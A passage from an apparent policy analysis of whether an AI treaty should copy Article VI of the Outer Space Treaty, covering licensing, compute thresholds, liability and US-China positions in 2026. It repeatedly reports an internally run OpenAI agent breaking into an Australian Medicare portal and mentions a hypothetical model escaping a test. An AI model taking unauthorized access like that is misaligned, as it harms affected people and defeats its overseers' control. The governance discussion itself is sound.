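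Without the prohibition, attributing the intrusion to the United States would achieve little, because Australia would still have to show that international law forbids one government to read another's non-public files. States do this to each other constantly, and no settled rule prohibits it. The Outer Space Treaty avoids this problem because its other articles prohibit certain conduct in space. To get compensation without proving a breach, Australia would also need something like the space treaties' liability rule.

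Continuing supervision might have helped Australia more than attribution. If OpenAI had been required to report such incidents promptly to an American regulator, and the regulator to warn affected countries, Australia would not have had to wait until September for an email to a public inbox.

Australia has instead turned to its own law. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. He presented mandatory reporting as part of the plan, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" it. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence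 for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI.

Existing Australian law has had little effect so far. The federal police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The problem is not limited to Australia. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. A new Australian offence could help close one of these gaps, but Australia would still need American cooperation to inspect a developer's systems in California or obtain its records.

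## The case for a treaty duty to license and supervise AI developers

A treaty modeled on Article VI would require the United States to supervise developers such as OpenAI and would make the United States responsible to other governments for what those developers do.

The proposals closest to such a treaty are modelled on nuclear inspection, chemical weapons treaties, civil aviation and bank regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and describes none based on space law. Anyone arguing for a duty like the one in Article VI therefore has to piece the case together from these works, none of which makes that argument itself.

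### Why the host state should answer for its developers

Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the way AI companies work spreads harm across borders. A developer in one country trains a model, firms elsewhere adapt it, and a flaw in the original reaches users whose governments never examined the model. Tran's example is a medical chatbot that a Southeast Asian firm builds on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, the firm's own government can act against the firm, but the law does not settle whether the American developer is liable.

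Only the government of the country where a developer works can search its offices, question its engineers under oath and order it to stop a training run. A foreign government can bar the developer from its market. That threat matters to a developer with many customers there, but it gives the foreign government little control over a system that the developer uses only internally.

An express duty would also remove much of the doubt about due diligence. States may already have to take reasonable measures to control AI developers, but governments disagree about whether such a duty applies in cyberspace and how much prevention it requires. A failure to comply with a licensing treaty would be easier to prove. A government complaining about the United States, for example, could check whether American statutes require developers to obtain a license, without having to show what American officials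 knew about a particular model.

Each country would keep its own regulator, as under Article VI. The United States and China could run quite different licensing systems, and neither would have to submit its companies to a world agency. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, makes a similar argument from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest of banking regulation to each country.

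Bank regulation shows that national supervisors can apply common rules to a few large firms. It is weaker support for a treaty, because the Basel Committee, which wrote many of those rules, cannot bind states. Space law is the better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a binding duty to supervise private operators.

### What three proposed treaties ask of states

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers artificial superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, wrote the strictest of the three texts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement, with articles and commentary. The agreement would stop, possibly for decades, the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all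 cognitive tasks.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Each state must not let "any entity within its jurisdiction" train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach that level.

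If a state breaks this agreement, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other parties may take "Protective Actions", which means sabotaging or bombing the facilities. The Council decides by consensus, so either founding member could block a finding against itself. But a party may take Protective Actions before the Council has reviewed them.

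The draft requires states to "prevent" a developer's training run, but does not treat the run as the state's own act. This leaves open whether a government that made every reasonable effort to prevent a run would be in breach. The International Court of Justice read a similar duty in the Genocide Convention as a duty to try. Whether the government is in breach might matter little in practice, because the right to take Protective Actions depends on what is happening at the data centre, and a government deceived by a secret private project could still lose the data centre.

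Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic "conditional" treaty. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. States would bear "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", which makes them answerable for their own enforcement but not explicitly for a developer who ignores an order to pause.

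This is fairly close to the second sentence of Article VI, with national institutes doing the supervising. Another proposal in their review, by Robert Trager and others, comes even closer to judging states by how they regulate. An international organization would certify countries that met common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Developers would need a licence to train above a threshold, and companies that rent out computing power could refuse unlicensed customers. The trade restrictions would give the duty an enforcement mechanism that Article VI lacks.

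Stauffacher proposes binding states only on extreme risks, meaning loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The binding rules would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that had also shown capabilities well beyond earlier systems. Everything else would remain under voluntary or national rules. The paper defines the dangerous models fairly carefully, but it does not specify what a government must do about a company building one, or what the government is responsible for if it does nothing, and a clause modelled on Article VI would specify both.

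Stauffacher also warns that ratification may be difficult. Only a few countries have the energy, chips, data, staff and money to build frontier models, and the others may see a treaty as an attempt to keep it that way. Stauffacher therefore wants binding rules to come with funded access to computing and open models, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty paired its restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without developers might find an Article VI-type duty easier to accept, since they would have nobody to license and could complain to a foreign developer's government, but it would not give them the access they want.

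### A draft clause

A clause that adapted Article VI to AI might read as follows:

> 1. Each Party bears international responsibility for covered AI activities that a public body or private company directs from its territory, or that a company incorporated there carries out, and for assuring that these activities conform to this treaty.
> 2. Covered activities are training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, using such a model within the organization that trained it, and releasing it to others.
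> 3. A private company may begin a covered activity only with prior authorization from the Party from whose territory it directs that activity. That Party shall supervise the activity for as long as it lasts.
> 4. A Party shall not permit computing on its territory for a covered activity that lacks this authorization.
> 5. For the purposes of this treaty, a company's conduct in a covered activity counts as the conduct of each Party responsible under paragraph 1.

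Paragraph 2 sets a compute threshold, whereas the 1967 treaty left "national activities" undefined. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest 10²¹ FLOP, a million times less than the top of Stauffacher's range. The clause uses 10²⁶ FLOP, at the low end of that range, because a duty this heavy should start with a small group of developers. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same figure for reporting.

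A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with a ninth as much in two years, about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the new model would fall outside the clause. Governments have never amended the Outer Space Treaty, so they would do better to put the threshold in an annex that a technical body can revise. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review their threshold at least once a year.

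A clause covering only release would have missed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running that agent internally, though such a clause would be simpler and would suit companies worried about secrecy. A clause covering only training would give the state no say over what the company did with the model afterwards. Covering all three stages would require more permissions, but a regulator could combine them, much as New Zealand's launch licences cover a series of flights.

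Developers can easily spread their work over several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for stopping the part within its reach. Paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 assign most of the work to one state without releasing the others. The country where managers direct the project issues the licence. The country of incorporation also remains responsible, even if the company moves its executives abroad. The country with the data centre must see the licence before the run starts. Nobody in India made that check before the launch of Swarm's satellites, which American regulators had refused to license.

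The regulator cannot test a model that has not been trained, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. Permission to train would therefore have to depend on facts about the company, such as its defences against theft, its plans for testing during the run and who has the authority to stop it. Scholefield and colleagues point out that inspectors already make such checks in other dangerous industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, reviews documents and interviews staff at nuclear sites to find out how seriously they take safety.

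Permission for internal use and release could depend on tests of the finished model, but these tests are still crude. Britain's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that does badly on a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon.

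A regulator could instead ask for a safety case, as Britain does for rocket launches, showing that the risks stay below a set limit. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Miotti and Wasil think it should. They concede that no developer can yet meet the ideal standard, which would include explaining how its system reaches its conclusions. Early licences would therefore certify that a company had prepared well more than that its model was safe, and a government responsible for the company would have reason to attach strict conditions.

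Supervising a training run would be more like supervising a launch than a satellite, because officials could visit the site. They could test saved versions of the model as training proceeds and compare the developer's figures with records from its computing supplier. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a hidden data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A run above 10²⁶ FLOP needs far more than 1,000 chips to finish in a reasonable time, which is another argument for a high threshold.

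Once the model is in use, the regulator would need logs of what the company's agents do, quick reports of incidents, a protected channel for employees to report problems, and the power to order a shutdown. These measures don't work if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and there is no single operator to instruct, so allowing publication would be the regulator's last effective decision about the model.

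Article VI gives governments no way to inspect how another state supervises its private actors, and rival states might want one for AI. The institute's draft lets the Executive Council order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours and no more than 20 inspections a year in any one country. A milder treaty could require each state to report the licences it has issued and the shutdowns it has ordered.

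Under paragraph 5, a government could not defend itself by showing that its inspectors had been careful, which settles in advance the question that has divided space lawyers. This rule is severe, because AI developers cannot always predict how their systems will behave. The argument for it is that the host state allowed the activity, benefits from it and holds the evidence, while the injured state had no say.

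The paragraph covers only what the company does, including through agents that it runs itself. If a criminal used a released model to write malicious software, the host state would not be responsible for that use, because it is not a covered activity. The state would still be responsible for the company's conduct if the company had released the model without the safeguards required by its licence.

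Negotiators who found attribution too harsh could shift the burden of proof instead. A tribunal would presume that the host state had supervised badly unless the state disclosed its records and showed otherwise. The injured country would no longer need evidence it cannot get, and a state that had supervised carefully would have a defence. This version probably has the better chance of ratification. Negotiators would have to delete paragraph 5 and also rewrite paragraph 1, because the words "bears international responsibility" would otherwise revive the argument of 1967.

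### Rules for the developer to break

Paragraph 1 obliges a state to assure that covered activities conform to the treaty, but so far the clause only requires developers to have a licence. As with the Medicare breach, attributing an agent's intrusion to the host state would achieve little unless the treaty also prohibited the intrusion.

Scher and colleagues propose clear rules, since a training run either exceeds the limit or does not. The conditional treaty's standard is "unacceptable risk", which each safety institute would have to define, so a company might receive permission in one country for a model that another country would have stopped. Stauffacher names outcomes to avoid, a standard that would be hard to apply to a developer before one of those outcomes has happened.

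Vague terms have already caused trouble in domestic US proposals. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan attaches duties to "severe risk", which it does not define, and to loss of control, which has no accepted measure. Khan adds that officials have still not settled which cyber incidents companies must report under a 2022 law.

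Rules that describe conduct would be easier to apply than rules that depend on measuring a capability. A short list of rules could prohibit developers from letting their agents enter computer systems without permission, and require them to protect model weights from theft, shut down an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and warn affected governments within, for example, 72 hours. A court could apply these rules without deciding how intelligent a model is. The rule governments most want may be a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons, but it would be harder to write because it would depend on the tests that Righetti criticizes.

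### How current laws measure up

Few governments today have a law that would meet such a treaty. The European Union's AI Act comes closest on supervision. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

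The EU's AI Act does not provide prior authorization, because a developer does not need the European Commission's approval before it trains or sells a model. The act also largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The Commission supervises American developers because they sell in Europe, which protects Europeans but would not fulfill a duty the United States owed to anyone else.

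New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Registration identifies the developers to officials, but it does not test a model or a training plan. OpenAI's plan, as reproduced by Khan, describes the act, California's law and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing common requirements. On that description, SB 315 also requires developers to disclose information but not to get permission.

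In the White House accord of September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is weaker than a treaty duty because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Regime | Permission beforehand | Supervision | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
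| EU AI Act | None; the developer notifies the Commission | Documents, tests, orders to restrict or withdraw a model, fines | Supervision, mainly of models on the European market |
| New York's RAISE Act | None; the developer registers | Published safety plans and incident reports | Limited supervision |
| Illinois SB 315 | None, if it matches the laws OpenAI groups it with | Disclosure duties of a similar kind | Limited supervision, on the same assumption |
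| White House accord | None | Company controls and outside auditors, with no legal force | Neither |

Two proposals from AI companies would go further, one more so than the other. OpenAI's plan would require developers to submit models to a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release. Unlike Article VI, it would not require authorization, because the center could not block a release and the company could go ahead if testing overran a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the center had enough staff to keep up.

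Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system, which it compared to the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. This would count as authorization for release and include one strong power of supervision. Because the proposal concerns deployments, the government might need further powers over training and internal use to satisfy the clause.

Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws in a single vote, as OpenAI's plan proposes, while the federal tests might take years to develop. In the meantime, the United States would have neither the state rules nor a working replacement. Under a treaty with a clause like Article VI, that gap would itself be a breach, which other governments could raise before any harm occurred.

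### Compensation for cross-border harm

Under the draft clause, a state would owe compensation only if it had breached the treaty. To cover harm that a model causes without any such breach, an AI treaty would need a separate liability rule, as space law has.

Tran compares several existing ways of compensating people for cross-border harm, though not the space treaties, and does not recommend a particular institution. One example is the international scheme that paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer was at fault. The same approach would suit people harmed by AI systems, who would struggle to prove fault when even the developer cannot fully explain the model.

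Tran objects that a public fund would let AI developers keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. Governments supported the vaccine scheme because they urgently needed people vaccinated, whereas AI developers mostly pursue commercial aims. Tran accepts that the objection is weaker where a government runs the AI system or is a partner in it.

Nuclear liability law offers a better model for a large accident. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault. Victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator must have cover for at least €700 million. The state where the reactor stands then adds at least €500 million, and the participating states together add at least €300 million more.

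Suppose a developer's agent shuts down hospital computers in another country and causes €2 billion of damage. Under the nuclear minimums, the victims would receive €1.5 billion, unless the law of the operator's country provided more. Under a rule like the one for objects that fall from space, the host state would owe the full €2 billion and could recover some of it from the developer under domestic law. Under a duty of due diligence, the host state would owe the victims nothing if it had supervised the developer properly.

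The space rule is better for victims and simpler to apply, but it makes one state pay the whole amount. The layered nuclear system makes the company pay first, which gives it and its insurer a reason to be careful. A treaty could combine the two by requiring the developer to carry insurance and making the host state liable for any damage above the insured amount. Few countries host frontier developers, and those that do are mostly rich, so the minimum sums would exclude fewer countries than Tran fears for AI as a whole.

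Channelling liability to one party is harder for AI than for reactors. A reactor has one operator, while a faulty AI product may involve the developer of the model, a firm that adapted it and a customer who used it badly. Tran considers it close to infeasible to identify the right party, and notes that a start-up could not bear such a risk. The problem is smaller for the activities in the draft clause. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, and a company that trains a model and runs it internally is much like a reactor operator. Once a model is released, the treaty could keep the developer liable for failures of control in the model itself and leave misuse by customers to ordinary law.

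Negotiators would also have to define damage. The Liability Convention's definition might leave out stolen files and the cost of restoring a network, so an AI treaty should list both. It should probably leave out slower harms that Tran discusses, such as biased decisions or the gradual loss of reliable information, because the victims would be hard to identify and their losses almost impossible to calculate. Even nuclear law, which deals with radiation injuries that take years to appear, sets time limits of ten years for most property claims and, under a 2004 protocol, thirty for personal injury.

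## The case against such a duty, and where the two sides part

No government has proposed an Article VI-type duty for AI, so the case against one has to come from arguments against AI treaties and government licensing in general. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, makes one of the fullest such arguments in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He opposes a central government regulator and writes of global oversight that "there is currently no path to achieving it".

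### A model is harder to watch than a rocket

AI models are harder for governments to supervise than rockets and satellites. A launch is expensive and easy for other governments to see, and radar can track whatever it leaves in orbit. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy the file, retrain it and run it in another country. Even unpublished models change often. Ball noted in 2025 that developers updated their models' weights almost every week, so a government could license one model and soon be supervising a different one. He also expected the cost of a capability that was expensive at the time to fall by about 90% within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to produce would cost $1 million two years later, and far more companies could afford it than a regulator could inspect.

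Frontier training is much easier to find. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), a co-author of the draft treaty to ban superintelligence, points out that one Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore draws as much power as a town. He tentatively estimates that about three factories make the main component of all advanced AI chips. He is less confident that inspectors could find small sites.

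Ball accepts much of this reply. Few companies build frontier models, so he thinks the law can cover them without a large expansion of government. He also expects new dangers to appear at the frontier first, which would give officials early warning of what many others will soon be able to do. But if costs fall as fast as he says, supervising the frontier would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a year or two. Article VI offers a larger benefit in space, where a government can supervise the same satellite until its mission ends.

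The comparison with rockets is weakest for models that a company uses only internally. Other states can detect a rocket by radar, but they have no similar way to detect an agent running on a developer's own computers. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. This difficulty is also a good reason to put the duty on the host state, because only the host state can easily make the company keep records and hand them over.

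Many governments are more worried about how companies and officials use AI than about how developers train it. Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, gives an example in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* of cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients with darker skin because the training data came mostly from rich countries. A duty that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover a specialized medical system trained with much less computing. Supporters have to concede this, but the duty would partly address another of Oweke's complaints, that countries share no rules on who is responsible when AI causes harm across borders.

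### An industry that governments already depend on

In 1967 the rule cost the few companies in space very little, but AI developers already have large businesses to protect. Scher compares AI with the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments restricted under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Comparing sales with stock market value exaggerates the gap. Scher guesses that the AI industry is roughly thirty times larger.

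Governments also rely on these companies for national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American developers had to keep their lead because they were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that sees a developer as part of its defence will hesitate to order it to shut down a model.

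The part of this objection about the industry's size is easier to answer. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford inspections, and the United States would have only about five such companies to supervise. The Montreal Protocol also shows that governments can restrict a product that companies are already selling. The part about dependence is harder to answer, because the space record gives little evidence that regulators are strict with companies their government wants to succeed. The FAA let Starship fly again before the investigation of its January 2025 break-up was complete, and the FCC licensed Swarm's commercial network within two years of its unauthorized launch, though both decisions may have been reasonable.

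### A responsible state may hide breaches or refuse permission

If a company's breach counts as the state's own, a government that reveals the breach provides evidence against itself. OpenAI told Australia directly about the Medicare intrusion. If a treaty had made the United States responsible for the intrusion, American officials would have had a reason to delay that message while their lawyers studied it. A government responsible only for its own supervision has the opposite incentive, because it can cite a prompt warning as proof that it was careful. Attribution might also allow developers' habits to count as state practice, as Durkee worries it could for space companies.

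This is a serious argument against attribution. A treaty could reduce the problem by making it a separate breach to hide an incident and limiting the consequences for a state that reports one on time. Someone would still have to discover what the state had hidden, so protecting employees who report incidents would matter a great deal.

Ball, by contrast, predicts that a central regulator would become a "legal chokepoint", where lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies would lobby for rules against AI products that compete with them. If a country had to answer to foreign governments for each licence, its officials would have another reason to refuse. Officials have been similarly cautious about space. When INTRASPACE proposed its nuclear-powered tug, an FAA manager drafted a letter saying that he could find no agency to supervise it in orbit. But the United States, Britain and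 France have all limited what companies must pay after an accident, which suggests that these governments do not fear private spaceflight.

Which of these happens probably depends on the country. A government that relies on a large domestic developer is more likely to protect it, while one with no developers loses little by refusing permission. A strict country might also drive companies abroad. President Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforced that, developers would find it harder to leave, and more of their computing would be within reach of American inspectors.

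### Whether regulators have the skill and money

Regulators in technical fields often defer to the companies they oversee, because the companies know more. Ball stresses that this can happen without corruption. He also doubts that Congress would fund a competent AI regulator, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support those controls, but Ball says the office lacks the money to enforce them properly and relies on outdated computer systems.

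He acknowledges that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable people despite government pay scales and slow recruitment. A small regulator overseeing a few developers could probably find the staff if it had a budget.

A treaty cannot make Congress provide that budget. It would give other governments grounds to complain if the regulator lacked the money to do its job, but no such complaint is known to have led Congress to spend more on supervising space companies.

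### Ball's private regulators

Ball instead proposes a market in private regulation. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies, which would write safety and security standards and audit AI developers against them once a year. Developers could choose one of these bodies or opt out. If a developer joined and passed its audits, people could not sue it in tort (the law on compensation for private wrongs) for harm that others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

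The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a test and commits wrongs against outsiders. Under his plan, OpenAI could therefore still face a lawsuit over an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

Several bodies would compete on cost and method, so a developer might be tempted to pick the most lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument", and it may be too blunt to use when there are so few frontier developers. If three of them shared a regulator, the commission would have to expose all three to lawsuits to punish one, and it might well overlook the problem instead.

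Ball expects private bodies to adapt faster than an agency because they can adopt new technology sooner, including AI systems that test other AI systems. This is plausible, but his paper presents a design without trial results. Credit rating agencies are also a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many highly rated securities failed. Ball does propose government audits of the private bodies and limits on staff with ties to the industry.

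As designed, Ball's plan would not satisfy an Article VI-type duty, because a developer could decline to join and keep training models. The American certificate for novel space missions has the same flaw. But a government could adopt most of the plan and require frontier developers to join one of the licensed bodies. Article VI does not require civil servants to do the supervising, and a state responsible for the result would have good reason to check the private regulators' work. The remaining disagreement with Ball would be over whether membership should be compulsory and whether the state owes the duty to other countries.

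His plan also has a drawback for foreigners. If American law protected certified developers from lawsuits over misuse, people harmed abroad could lose the chance to sue in American courts. They would then depend more on whatever compensation the treaty provided.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, resisted binding limits for most of 2026. In June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

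On 24 September, before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He also claimed that China took the same position (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). That claim is doubtful, since Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

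The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI. The White House and China's State Council described it in nearly identical words, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither description includes a duty to supervise companies. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

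Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply.

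Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Yet he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). These statements are compatible if he would accept a bargain between two governments but not an international regulator. An Article VI-type duty could fit that position, because each country would license its own companies, but it would still require the mandatory licensing that his June order rejected.

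The most specific result from Shenzhen was an agreement between the two leaders, reported by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a firm agreement of this kind would cover only what governments do themselves.

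In its statements, China is more favorable to regulation but does not accept responsibility to other countries for what Chinese developers do. Its domestic framework singles out the most advanced systems, and its rules call for rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to GCSP. China might therefore accept a duty to supervise developers more readily than responsibility for their conduct.

Some developers want more regulation than the Trump administration does. OpenAI has proposed compulsory federal testing, and Anthropic would let the government block a release. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and that researchers had to leave their "default path". VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development. But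 the OpenAI and Anthropic plans are for domestic law. A company could welcome one federal regulator in place of several state laws and still oppose a treaty.

### Does attribution add anything to due diligence?

In many cases, attribution would not change the result. Under a licensing treaty, the United States would have been in breach over the Medicare intrusion with or without it.

Attribution matters when the host state supervised carefully, or when nobody abroad can prove that it did not. A presumption of poor supervision would address the problem of proof, but only attribution would make a state responsible for a breach that no reasonable regulator could have prevented. Such breaches may be more common with AI than in spaceflight, because developers cannot always predict what their systems will do.

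No court has applied attribution under Article VI, so there is little evidence on whether it would make governments more careful. Ball's history of American product liability offers a distant comparison. From the 1960s, most American states made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they had been careful. Reformers wanted to give companies a reason to invest in safety. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment were struggling to get insurance. Ball takes this as a warning, though he records that others considered the strict rule necessary. His history also concerns companies paying damages, and governments held responsible for a breach may respond differently.

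### Can a treaty define the activity?

GCSP sees a rough consensus forming around 10²⁶ FLOP. South Korea's AI law and the Chinese framework both use a figure near that as a reference point, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar one. GCSP's article promotes a report that recommends such a threshold, so GCSP has a stake in finding agreement. Still, similar figures in three very different political systems are encouraging for anyone drafting a treaty.

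Ball objects that thresholds based on a model's features go out of date. Developers began to improve models through extensive further training after the initial run. The resulting "reasoning" models were clearly at the frontier, but many existing thresholds would have missed them. He would regulate companies instead, including all their models, how they use them internally, and their security.

This suggestion would improve the draft clause. A state needs to know which companies it must answer for, and a list of companies would not need weekly updates because it changes more slowly than a list of models. Negotiators would still need a test for listing a company, such as its yearly spending on training, and a rule to stop companies from splitting the work among subsidiaries.

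The boundary could fail if developers learn to train frontier models on chips scattered over many small sites. Ball cites early experiments with this method, which have so far produced only modest models. Scher describes a possible defence of limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data, since large training runs depend on that exchange much more than ordinary use does. He admits that better methods of scattered training might defeat it.

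### Real supervision or paper licences?

States have a mixed record of authorizing private space activity and a poor record of supervising it. Most licensing laws came decades after the treaty. The FCC refused to authorize Swarm's satellites, but it didn't discover their launch, or Dish's fuel shortage, in time to act. AI regulators would depend even more on continuing supervision, because some of the most worrying incidents have involved agents that companies were running internally.

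Their one advantage would be that inspectors can walk into a data centre. Researchers are also working on ways to check what the chips inside have computed. In one method that Scher describes, the owner declares which computations the chips performed and gives an inspector enough information to repeat a small sample on other machines. If the results match, the rest of the declaration is probably true. Scher calls this research early-stage, so a treaty signed soon could not rely on it.

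A treaty could at least make it easier to recognize licences issued without real supervision. Each state could report how many applications it had refused, how many inspections it had made and how often it had ordered a developer to stop. Other governments would reasonably ask to see the inspection reports of a regulator that had never refused an application, even though all its applicants might have been good companies.

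### Would the United States accept it?

A treaty without the United States would leave out most of the developers it needs to cover, and joining would normally require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Other countries could restrict trade with American companies until the United States joined. American officials would presumably resist this, since they have already objected to European space rules that would apply to American companies.

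Current evidence suggests that such a duty would not be accepted. The June order rejected licensing, and Trump has offered only moderate regulation, with no written terms. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations with China allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing joint ones in only eight weeks. The Soviet Union dropped its proposed ban on private spaceflight within about eighteen months, by which time its relations with the United States had improved.

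The incident channel could lead the United States to accept a small part of the duty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. This would be a modest form of continuing supervision, but it would not make the government responsible for a company's conduct or give it the power to refuse permission.

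The two countries would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would qualify under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.
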